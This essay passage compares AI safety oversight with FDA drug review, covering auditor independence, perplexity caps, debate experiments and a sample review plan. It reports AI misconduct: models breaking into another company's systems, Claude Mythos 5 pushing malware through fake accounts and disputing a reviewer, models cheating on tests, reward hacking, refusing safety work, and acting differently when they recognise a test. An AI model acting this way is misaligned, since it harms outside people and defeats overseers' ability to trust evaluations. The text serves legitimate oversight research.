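- Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including the models' raw written reasoning, a large number of transcripts from earlier runs, and safety case documents. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether they get it.
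- OpenAI approves the individual assessors and can screen them for conflicts of interest. At the FDA, the agency screens the people who judge the sponsor.
- Transluce takes no fee. It controls its own report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information.
- Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The board's safety committee gets the unredacted version.

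The last restriction is the most serious. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls on an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release was mainly responsible. Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, later published their own investigations. Outsiders can therefore examine such models after something has gone wrong, but under Transluce's terms they could not publish a warning about one beforehand.

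Another of the four groups has already had a dispute with OpenAI over access. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would spend four months examining training, testing and internal use at OpenAI. Less than three weeks later, its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had reduced this to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called that a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) noted that the limits might leave Apollo unable to reach a conclusion.

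Outsiders can't easily tell who is right about the original deal. Before the dispute, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the pilots in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argued that they fell short of a September pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators employee-level access. Still, the public knows about the dispute because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Tristan Massie's dissent on aducanumab reached the committee because his managers insisted. An outside assessor needs equivalent protection in its contract, because nobody inside the company has to take its side.

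Other reviewers work from outside the companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades developers in six domains. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, came first overall, OpenAI led on risk assessment, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index gives companies a reason to disclose more, but OpenAI's lead rested on a broader set of evaluations and varied outside testing. These are measures of effort, and a drug sponsor could likewise run many trials and still have a drug that doesn't work.

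### Who should pay the auditors

A developer that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Suppose that five firms would each have a 30% chance of passing a borderline system, and that their judgements are independent. If an overseer picks the firm, the system passes 30% of the time. If the developer can sound out all five and hire whichever is most favourable, the chance that at least one would pass it is

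*1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%*

This can happen without any auditor being dishonest. The figures are invented, but a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested the underlying problem. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studied factories that hired their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In the treatment group, auditors were assigned at random, were paid from a central pool, and had a sample of their readings rechecked. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Pollution is easier to recheck than a model's behaviour, so the same reform might work less well for AI, though auditors have the same incentive to please whoever hires them.

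The timetable makes this worse. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies must hire their auditors by the end of December, but the dates for standards on internal controls fall in January. Each company will therefore have chosen its auditor before anyone has settled what the audit covers. California may supply some rules. OpenAI supports two state bills there, one on standards for AI auditors and one on the infrastructure for independent assessments.

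Transluce refuses payment, but an assessor can still depend on a developer for access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, and an assessor who hopes to be let back in could lose that chance by writing a harsh report. The drug studies did not measure this kind of tie, but judging by their results on sponsor-only ties, an assessor who works with several developers is probably a safer choice than one who has worked with only one.

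### Choosing the endpoint: the dispute over perplexity

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic argued in public about how to measure a model's progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers agree on limits that none of them will cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. The limits would be based on perplexity "and other measurements".

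Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. The model reads a passage in small pieces, called tokens, and gives a probability to each possible next one. Its loss is the average of

*−ln (probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next)*

and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A lower score means better prediction. On a set of OpenAI's private code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If that uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the model was about as unsure as someone choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. At a loss of about 0.76, or 2.1 tokens, models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki puts the next burst of new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

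The measure has some of the virtues of a good primary endpoint. It is a single number, OpenAI has tracked it since at least 2019, and it has remained useful while other benchmarks became too easy. Publishing it also put OpenAI at some disadvantage, because competitors can use it to see how far along the company is.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, released Anthropic's own curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he argued that it was a poor basis for a limit. One of his objections is that it misses everything that happens after pretraining:

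| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on a general capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about the same | 149 |

(The o3 figure is from Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.)

Reinforcement learning produced much of the difference. Kaplan worries that developers who can't improve pretraining would do more reinforcement learning instead, which may be more dangerous. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress a cap would leave untouched. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (interval 35% to 75%). If that holds elsewhere, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. It might not hold, because companies under a cap would put all their effort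 into the uncapped part.

In medical terms, perplexity is a surrogate endpoint, like plaque removal with aducanumab. Perplexity can be useful and still mislead about a particular product, as it did with GPT-4o and o3.

The scores also can't be compared between companies, because each tests its models on its own code. Even on identical text, two models that predict equally well can get different losses per token. If both have a total loss of 900 on a passage, the model that splits it into 1,000 tokens scores 0.90, and the model that splits it into 900 tokens scores 1.00. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raised the possibility that OpenAI's graph doesn't correct for a change in tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A third party could solve most of the problem by testing every model on the same secret text and dividing the total loss by the number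 of characters.

Cheating is harder to prevent, partly because a developer under a capability limit wants its model to look weak. Drug sponsors want their endpoints to look good, so FDA statisticians don't have to check whether a drug is better than it looks. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the absurd example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to a letter that does occur. Subtler versions would be hard to spot, so auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to bring out abilities that the company had hidden.

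Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. Pachocki does not name one, while Kaplan suggests embedded evaluators and independent testers. Who judges compliance seems the more important half of the dispute, because two companies bound by the same limit would each have an interest in a lenient measure, and neither should choose it alone. Kaplan's criticism shows that a competitor can write a good opposing document, but competitors will not do so for every release, and they may be less critical of practices they share.

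### Arguments for and against an "FDA for AI"

People were comparing AI oversight with the FDA well before these arrangements existed. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued that developers of the most powerful models should have to prove their safety to a regulator, as drug companies do. It praised the FDA's wide access to information and its contact with companies throughout development, and called for compulsory industry fees to fund independent scrutiny. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) pointed out that a drug company must show that its product is effective as well as safe, and AI debates often skip effectiveness. It also said that the FDA's power to keep products off the market forces companies to produce knowledge that would otherwise not exist.

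This last argument fits the evidence from medicine well. FDA statisticians can rerun a sponsor's analysis because the sponsor cannot sell its product until it hands over the data, whereas Transluce and Apollo have to negotiate with AI developers for the data they need.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA's power, is more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell argued that approval regulation would fit the most advanced models badly if governments simply copied it. The product is hard to define, and nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms. The harms can also spread well beyond the user, and many companies and people shape what a model ends up doing. Carpenter and Ezell did not reject approval altogether. They thought better tests and experience with other rules could remove some of the obstacles.

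Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds an objection about timing. It points out that tests on the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Unlike a dangerous pill, a dangerous model might do harm while it is still in the laboratory.

This counts more against copying the advisory committee, which meets near the end of the process, than against copying the FDA as a whole. A company that wants to try a new drug on people must first file an application with the agency and wait 30 days, during which the FDA can stop the trial. OpenAI calls for safety documents at about the same stage, before a training run continues, but OpenAI itself decides whether the run goes ahead.

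**Models change after review.** A drug tablet stays the same after approval, but a developer can retrain its model, connect it to new tools or loosen its safeguards within days. GPT-4o and o3 show how far two products with similar pretraining can diverge. For medical devices that contain AI, the FDA lets manufacturers describe planned changes in advance, along with how they will test them, and then make those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan may need another review. The same rule could work for general models if somebody lists the changes that matter, though the list would be much longer and would rest on guesswork at first.

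**AI safety testing has no settled equivalent of the clinical trial.** Some tests come close. The Frontier Model Forum describes one in which novices try to carry out a simulated version of the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. That test has a control group, an outcome chosen in advance and a measurable difference between the groups. No such comparison exists for the risk that a model will escape its developer's control.

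Safety tests can also miss rare failures. If a model fails with probability *p* on each task, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives an upper limit on *p* of roughly 3 ÷ *n*. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, which would mean 30,000 failures a day for a model handling 100 million tasks daily. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't act differently when it detects a test. Drug trials also miss rare side effects, which regulators discover after approval. A developer can withdraw a hosted model within minutes, but not one whose files people have already downloaded.

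**Few experts lack ties to the developers.** People who know how to test the developers' models have usually worked for a developer, collaborated with one or depended on one for access. Apollo, for example, had done joint research with OpenAI before its pilot. Medicine has the same problem in its smaller specialties, though there it was partly a failure of recruitment. A review panel can hear from these experts without giving them votes, so it needs fewer of them as voting members than it may seem. Statisticians, security engineers and people who have assessed safety cases in aviation can judge whether the evidence supports an argument, if a specialist is there to answer their questions.

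The objections about changing models and missing experts thus mostly concern differences of degree. The lack of an accepted test is a more fundamental difference. An FDA committee argues about whether a drug passed a test that everyone accepts, but an AI panel would often have to decide first whether the test is valid.

### A review plan for one release

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that can find and exploit flaws in software. The developer claims that, with its safeguards on, fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts to use the model for a cyberattack succeed. The overseer could be a regulator or, for now, a board's safety committee that has agreed to follow the plan.

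| Weeks before release | Step | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The developer files each safety claim, the test for it and the result that would refute it | Medicine: checking against the protocol exposed the celecoxib problem |
| 12 | The overseer picks the assessors and pays them from a pool, leaving out anyone tied only to this developer | Medicine for the exclusion, pollution audits for the payment |
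| 12 to 4 | About six assessors repeat some tests and add their own | Medicine: NICE's outside critiques visibly shaped most draft decisions |
| 12 to 4 | They get complete transcripts and a version without safeguards | Medicine for raw data, judgement for the rest |
| 4 to 3 | The developer's text closes, then the assessors write a reply, with any dissent signed | Medicine, but mostly one case, aducanumab |
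| 3 | Panel members receive both documents, with results as failures out of attempts | Judgement: experiments on formats are mixed |
| 1 | The panel questions both sides and votes simultaneously, with reasons | Medicine for the voting, judgement for the division of time |
| 0 | The overseer publishes the votes, the dissents and a list of what it removed | Judgement |
| Afterwards | Listed changes or incidents trigger a new review | Judgement, with a model in device rules |

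The opening step would catch a problem before anyone ran a test. If the developer planned 500 attempts and all of them failed, the true success rate could still be 3 ÷ 500, or 0.6%, which is six times the 0.1% the developer claims. Supporting that claim would take about 3,000 attempts, all of them failures. The overseer can send the plan back in week 12, when it is still easy to fix.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes the same basic design, in which assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's claims. It works best for claims specific enough to clearly fail a test, rather than general assurances such as "We take monitoring seriously." For instance, OpenAI says that a central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. An assessor can check this by asking for a halt on an ordinary working day and timing it.

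Now suppose that the developer runs its 3,000 attempts and none succeeds, but the assessors, using better methods of attack, succeed in 4 of 1,000. Their rate is 0.4%, and even the low end of its 95% interval (0.11% to 1.02%) is above the claimed limit. The panel should then answer two questions, as the committee on the antibiotic Synercid did:

1. Does the evidence show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts succeed?
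2. Should the developer release this version, under the conditions it proposes?

A member could reasonably vote no on the first question and yes on the second, for example if the developer will offer the model only to vetted security firms that need it to repair their software. If the two questions were combined, the developer could present that member's yes vote as support for its claim.

Twelve weeks is long for an industry that may release several models a year, and the American framework allows at most 30 days. If the overseer has only a month, it should keep a standing team of assessors inside the company and have the developer file claims during training, so that the final month covers only what has changed. The overseer can compromise on the public format and length of the hearing, but it should keep the closed text, the assessors' access to transcripts and their right to publish a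 disagreement. Without these, the panel would again have only the developer's account to read.

Nobody has tried the whole plan, and the steps supported by evidence from medicine were tested on committees backed by a government agency. The list of changes that trigger a new review is the part most likely to be wrong. A sensible first version would include any further reinforcement learning, any new tool that lets the model act outside the conversation, any loosening of safeguards, and any serious incident during internal use. After each incident, the overseer can check whether the list covered the change that caused it, and add that change if not.

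## When an AI system argues its own case

The review plan for a single release assumes that people at the developer write the safety claims and answer the panel's questions. An AI model can do much of that work itself. It can summarise its own test results, reply to an overseer who doubts them, or write and grade the tests. Medicine has no direct precedent for this, because a drug cannot argue for its own approval. But researchers have run many experiments in which AI systems argue before a judge, and some of these measure how much worse people decide when they hear only one side, which nobody has measured at the FDA.

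A model can tailor its case to each reader much more closely than a sponsor. A company rehearses one presentation and gives it in public to the whole committee. A model can write one version for the statistician and another for the patient representative, after discarding dozens of drafts of each. It may also find out who its readers are. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that an open-source agent it had put in a closed test environment identified the institute by name and inferred who one of the human operators was. An easy safeguard is to send every panel member the same text and keep all questions to the model in one transcript that everyone can read.

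A model's stake is harder to deal with. Conflict-of-interest forms cover mainly financial interests, and a model has none. If its account of itself is slanted, the most likely cause is something it learned in training, which the developer may not know about and the model may be unable to report. Recusing the model doesn't help, because another copy would have the same slant. Nobody can prosecute a model for lying to a federal agency, so a named person at the developer should sign for its statements to the panel.

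### One adviser or two

Researchers call it "consultancy" when one AI adviser argues for an answer and a judge questions the adviser. In a "debate", two advisers argue for opposite answers. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024; a different Khan from the one who studied the stomach and bowel committee) tested both formats. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they could not read. The advisers could read and quote the story, and a tool marked the quotations that matched the text. Both formats ran for three rounds and at most 900 words. The researchers made the lone adviser argue for the wrong answer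 half the time.

| Share of correct verdicts | No adviser | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Even a lone adviser that was wrong half the time helped people a good deal, probably because they could question it and rely on the verified quotations. The researchers also made the advisers more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made AI judges more accurate in debates but, worryingly, less accurate with a lone adviser. *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains that the stronger the lone adviser was, the more often judges agreed with it, whether or not it was right.

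The reading task suits debate because the advisers have evidence that the judge lacks. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with AI models as judges. Debate beat the lone adviser on all of them. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. On the reading tasks, debate did no better than giving the judge the article.

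Kenton's team also let the lone adviser choose which answer to defend, as a real advocate would. The judges were equally convinced whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. With an opponent present, judges did slightly worse when the adviser was right and much better when it was wrong.

### Newer results, and where debate fails

Two later experiments tested whether debate can correct people who start with a mistaken belief. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about the disease. Debate improved their accuracy by 6.9% overall, while a lone adviser reduced it by 1.3%.

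*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 human participants in total. The experiments covered ten unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as supersonic airliners. Each judge chose between two statements before and after reading arguments written by Claude Opus 4.5.

| Judge | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
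|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | One adviser | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement among people is probably smaller than it looks. The debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give, so part of the rise may be a return to chance. Based on the percentages, the debate group probably had about 92 judges and the other group about 80. With groups that small, a gap like the one between their final scores would arise by chance about one time in four. Still, human judges did better with debate than with a lone adviser in all three studies, which is more convincing than any one of them.

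The mixed results for AI judges are a reason for caution about automating the panel. Debate clearly helped GPT-5.2 and clearly hurt Gemma. Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse, but that could be chance. Most of these models already knew more about the topics than the human judges did, so they had less to learn from the arguments and more room to be misled by them.

Carro and colleagues also tested groups. With each person's vote weighted by their stated confidence, the accuracy of group decisions rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges after they had read the debate did not improve accuracy (63.0% before they talked, 62.2% after). This seems to conflict with the estimate by Canen and Iaryczower that deliberation makes FDA committees more accurate. But the judges were strangers who talked for three to ten minutes about a subject none of them knew, whereas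 committee members bring different expertise. An organiser could find out which result applies by asking members to record a private vote and a confidence score before and after they talk.

When seven copies of the same AI model judged as a panel, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer during discussion 16.5% of the time, but a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. When the panel mixed models from different developers, minority judges gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. If an overseer uses AI reviewers at all, they should come from several companies.

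### How well a lone adviser matches a lone sponsor

The judges in the reading experiment could not read the story, and FDA committee members do not see the patient records, so both depend on what an advocate chooses to show them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that when people played the adviser in an earlier experiment, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Medtronic did something similar when it left the failed trial's less favorable comparisons off its summary slide.

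The experiments resemble advisory committee hearings much less closely in how often the advocate is wrong. The FDA eventually approved 78% of the new drugs in Daval's comparison, and if those approvals were correct, a committee that believed every sponsor would have been right 78% of the time. In the experiments, where the adviser's side is assigned at random, a judge who believed every adviser would be right 50% of the time. Kenton and colleagues conceded in 2024 that this makes it easy for debate to outperform a lone adviser. The experiments therefore exaggerate how often a one-sided hearing ends in a mistake. They are more useful for studying the cases that hearings exist to catch, in which the advocate is wrong.

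*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) reports a fairer test. A model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its answer, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker AI model judged whether the answer was correct. The critic's role is closer to that of an FDA reviewer, who may support the sponsor, than to that of a debater who has to oppose.

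Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models and made no measurable difference in the other two. Where it helped, scores rose by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, mostly because judges stopped accepting wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of merely summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense. An outside assessor with a few weeks and partial access to a model may know little more than the panel does, in which case its reply will add little.

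A single independent critique provided nearly all the benefit, which fits the effect of Massie's written review at the aducanumab hearing. Adding rebuttals made no difference, so an organiser short of time can probably drop the closing exchanges and keep the opposing document. But the judges in this experiment were AI models checking code and puzzles, and a human panel might benefit more from rebuttals.

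Hearing from one source is not always harmful. The harm seems to arise when the source is trying to win. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant that had no assigned side did substantially better than they had on their own, and better than the assistant did alone.

Expert panel members may resist a lone advocate better than the volunteers in these experiments, but only on subjects they know. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that AI models were equally persuasive for true and false claims when the listener was unsure. They were less persuasive when they argued for a falsehood to people who were already confident of the truth. But 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so confidence alone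 is a poor sign that someone is right. Members of an AI safety panel will often be unsure, since some risks have no accepted test.

The comparison with sponsors therefore supports giving a panel an opposing document, but it does not show how many bad decisions that document would prevent.

### Models trained to win approval

A sponsor has an obvious motive to persuade, but a model might learn to persuade without anyone intending it. In a common training method, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. If the raters can't tell a correct answer from a wrong but convincing one, training rewards both.

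Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported exactly this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method just described). They trained small models on two tasks with known answers: answering questions about a long passage and solving programming problems. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program.

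After the models were trained, the evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were barely more accurate. On the reading task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the training and from 47% to 70% in another. On the programming task, it rose by 18 percentage points. The models had learned to invent or select supporting evidence, and to write programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests but failed harder ones.

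These numbers have not held up well. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the second model, which supplied the reward, never saw the passage. The model in training saw a version that was too short to determine the answer in about 86–88% of cases, so it learned to sound right because it could not learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues corrected this and made other changes, including using a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the harmful pattern disappeared.

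Their correction is incomplete because they reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. When they used the shortened passages again with the newer model, the pattern still did not appear, so the missing text may not have been the whole cause. They don't dispute that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead.

The original experiment is thus weak evidence about how developers train models now, but better evidence about what can happen when whoever gives the reward cannot see the facts. An overseer who reads only summaries cannot see them either, so the same thing could happen again if a developer used overseers' acceptance of summaries to train a model. The simplest precaution is for developers to keep panel votes and comments out of the training data.

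One possible fix is to add an opponent to the training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using ratings from a weaker AI model in place of human ratings, a method called RLAIF. Without an opponent, the model soon learned to make the judge accept wrong answers, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When a critic was rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

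| Training method | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key, with no judge | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with an answer key. In early trials it also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length, writing longer and longer critiques until it won almost every case. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which sometimes left the critic too little room to explain itself properly. An opponent rewarded for winning is another advocate, so a panel that hears from an AI critic should expect the same problem and ask how the developer trained it.

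### Why conduct in a test may not carry over

In July 2026, AISI was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters. One of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test. Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that the model told a maintainer of the project, "I don't think your warning is fair." It also created fake accounts to press for the code's acceptance. AISI (2026) said the incident caused no real-world harm.

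This was a small, dishonest example of a model arguing its own case. After a human reviewer objected to its work, the model disputed the objection and manufactured public support. AISI's security team found out by noticing unusual data transfers.

AISI's researchers then replayed the situation in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies did similar things, though less prominently. According to AISI, telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce how often it attacked.

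A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual because it expects someone to be watching, or worse because it concludes that nobody can get hurt. In the second case, a developer can dismiss a bad result as a product of the test. AISI's replays make that excuse hard to accept, because the model had poor grounds for believing the targets were simulated, and correcting that belief did not improve its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

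Good conduct in a recognised test deserves less weight, for much the same reason as the results of the MDMA trials, where blinding failed. Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and misbehaves in 0.1% of those, but misbehaves in 2% of the tests that it takes for real work. The measured rate is

*0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%*

while the rate in real work is 2%, about seven times higher. Running more tests would only measure the wrong number more precisely.

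The figures are invented, but the problem has already come up. In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less than Mythos 5 and more often said they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Only an improvement from better training should carry over to ordinary use. Comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't would help a little, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Records of real use are better evidence, but they are available only after release.

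The published safety evidence gave little indication of the incident. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic said the model behaved in tests roughly like an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.8. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI both later found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested in the attack scenario. Both findings could be accurate, since an overall assessment can hide a bad result on one kind of behaviour. A panel should ask for the result in the worst category as well as the overall judgement.

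### When models produce or review the evidence

Developers have disclosed more about models that review safety evidence than about models that draft the final report. The largest documented review followed a separate group of incidents, in which Anthropic's Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access but were mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic used Claude to search 9.2 million transcripts for similar behaviour. A person spending one minute on each transcript would need about 153,000 hours, or roughly 85 years of full-time work, so without an AI reviewer nearly all of them would realistically have gone unread.

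The obvious objection is that Claude was reviewing Claude. Anthropic has tested for one kind of favouritism by checking whether its models rate a transcript more highly when told that Claude wrote it. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this model and Claude Opus 4.6 raised their ratings by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a clearer bias. The small increases are reassuring about deliberate or reflexive loyalty, but the test does not check for shared blind spots. A reviewer trained in much the same way as the model under review may find the same bad reasons convincing, regardless of who it is told wrote them.

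People can check for blind spots by reading a random sample of the transcripts that the reviewer passed. If they read 300 and find no missed problems, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1% (3 ÷ 300), or 92,000 missed problems across 9.2 million transcripts. Reading 30,000 and finding none would lower that limit to about 920. An overseer could also plant transcripts with known faults and count how many the reviewer catches, or have another company's model do part of the review.

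Anthropic also signed an agreement with METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, for an independent eight-week investigation that can be extended. METR gets transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and Anthropic staff may share confidential information with it. This is a much better check on Claude's review than a second review by Claude.

Models can also damage the evidence while producing it. In July 2026, AISI reported that models cheated in all of its tests of cyber capability. A model may then have earned its score by finding a way around the task, so somebody has to read how it got the answer.

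A model that helps to build safety tests could sabotage them, and AISI has also looked for this. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues had four advanced models work as coding assistants on safety research inside a simulated AI lab. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to do some of the work. Refusals are at least visible, but they can skew results in the same way as patients dropping out of a trial. If a model refuses the tests it would do worst on, its results on the rest will look too good, so the report should list every test it refused.

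### How much a model's word is worth

A model's statement about itself is useful to the extent that a safe model and an unsafe one would say different things. In odds,

*odds that the model is safe, after the statement = odds before × (chance that a safe model says this ÷ chance that an unsafe model says this)*

Suppose an overseer thinks a model is 80% likely to be safe (odds of 4 to 1) and asks it whether it would ever attack a real company. Suppose also that the answer would be no 99% of the time from a safe model and 90% of the time from an unsafe one. A denial then multiplies the odds of safety by 1.1, raising the probability only from 80% to 81.5%. An admission is ten times as likely from an unsafe model, so it lowers the probability from 80% to about 29%.

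A model's admissions can be valuable even when its reassurances are nearly worthless. Similarly, an advisory committee learns more from a drug company's concessions than from its praise for its own product. Admissions are not proof, however, because models make things up, and a safe model might confess to something it would never do if the questioner seems to expect a confession.

Mythos 5 shows another limit. It correctly said that an attack would harm real people, and an overseer's only mistake would have been to infer that it would not attack. What a model knows and what it will do are separate questions, and answering the second requires evidence from its conduct. Asking was still worthwhile, because AISI learned something from comparing the model's answers with its actions that it could not have learned from either alone.

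A model's testimony is most useful when it points to something a person can check. The model may be able to find the one important step in a record of thousands, or name the file that contradicts its developer's summary. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* analyses exchanges in which a person checks a model's claims one round at a time. Its guarantees depend on how often a check misses a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in checking.

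If those rates are at most 30% and 10%, a false claim passes one check at most 40% of the time. It passes five checks at most 0.4⁵, or about 1%, of the time, provided the checks are independent. Asking the same model five questions about the same summary amounts to little more than one check. Reading a log, rerunning the test, searching records of real use and interviewing the engineer who ran the test come much closer to four. The panel should choose the checks, because the model could choose ones it will pass.
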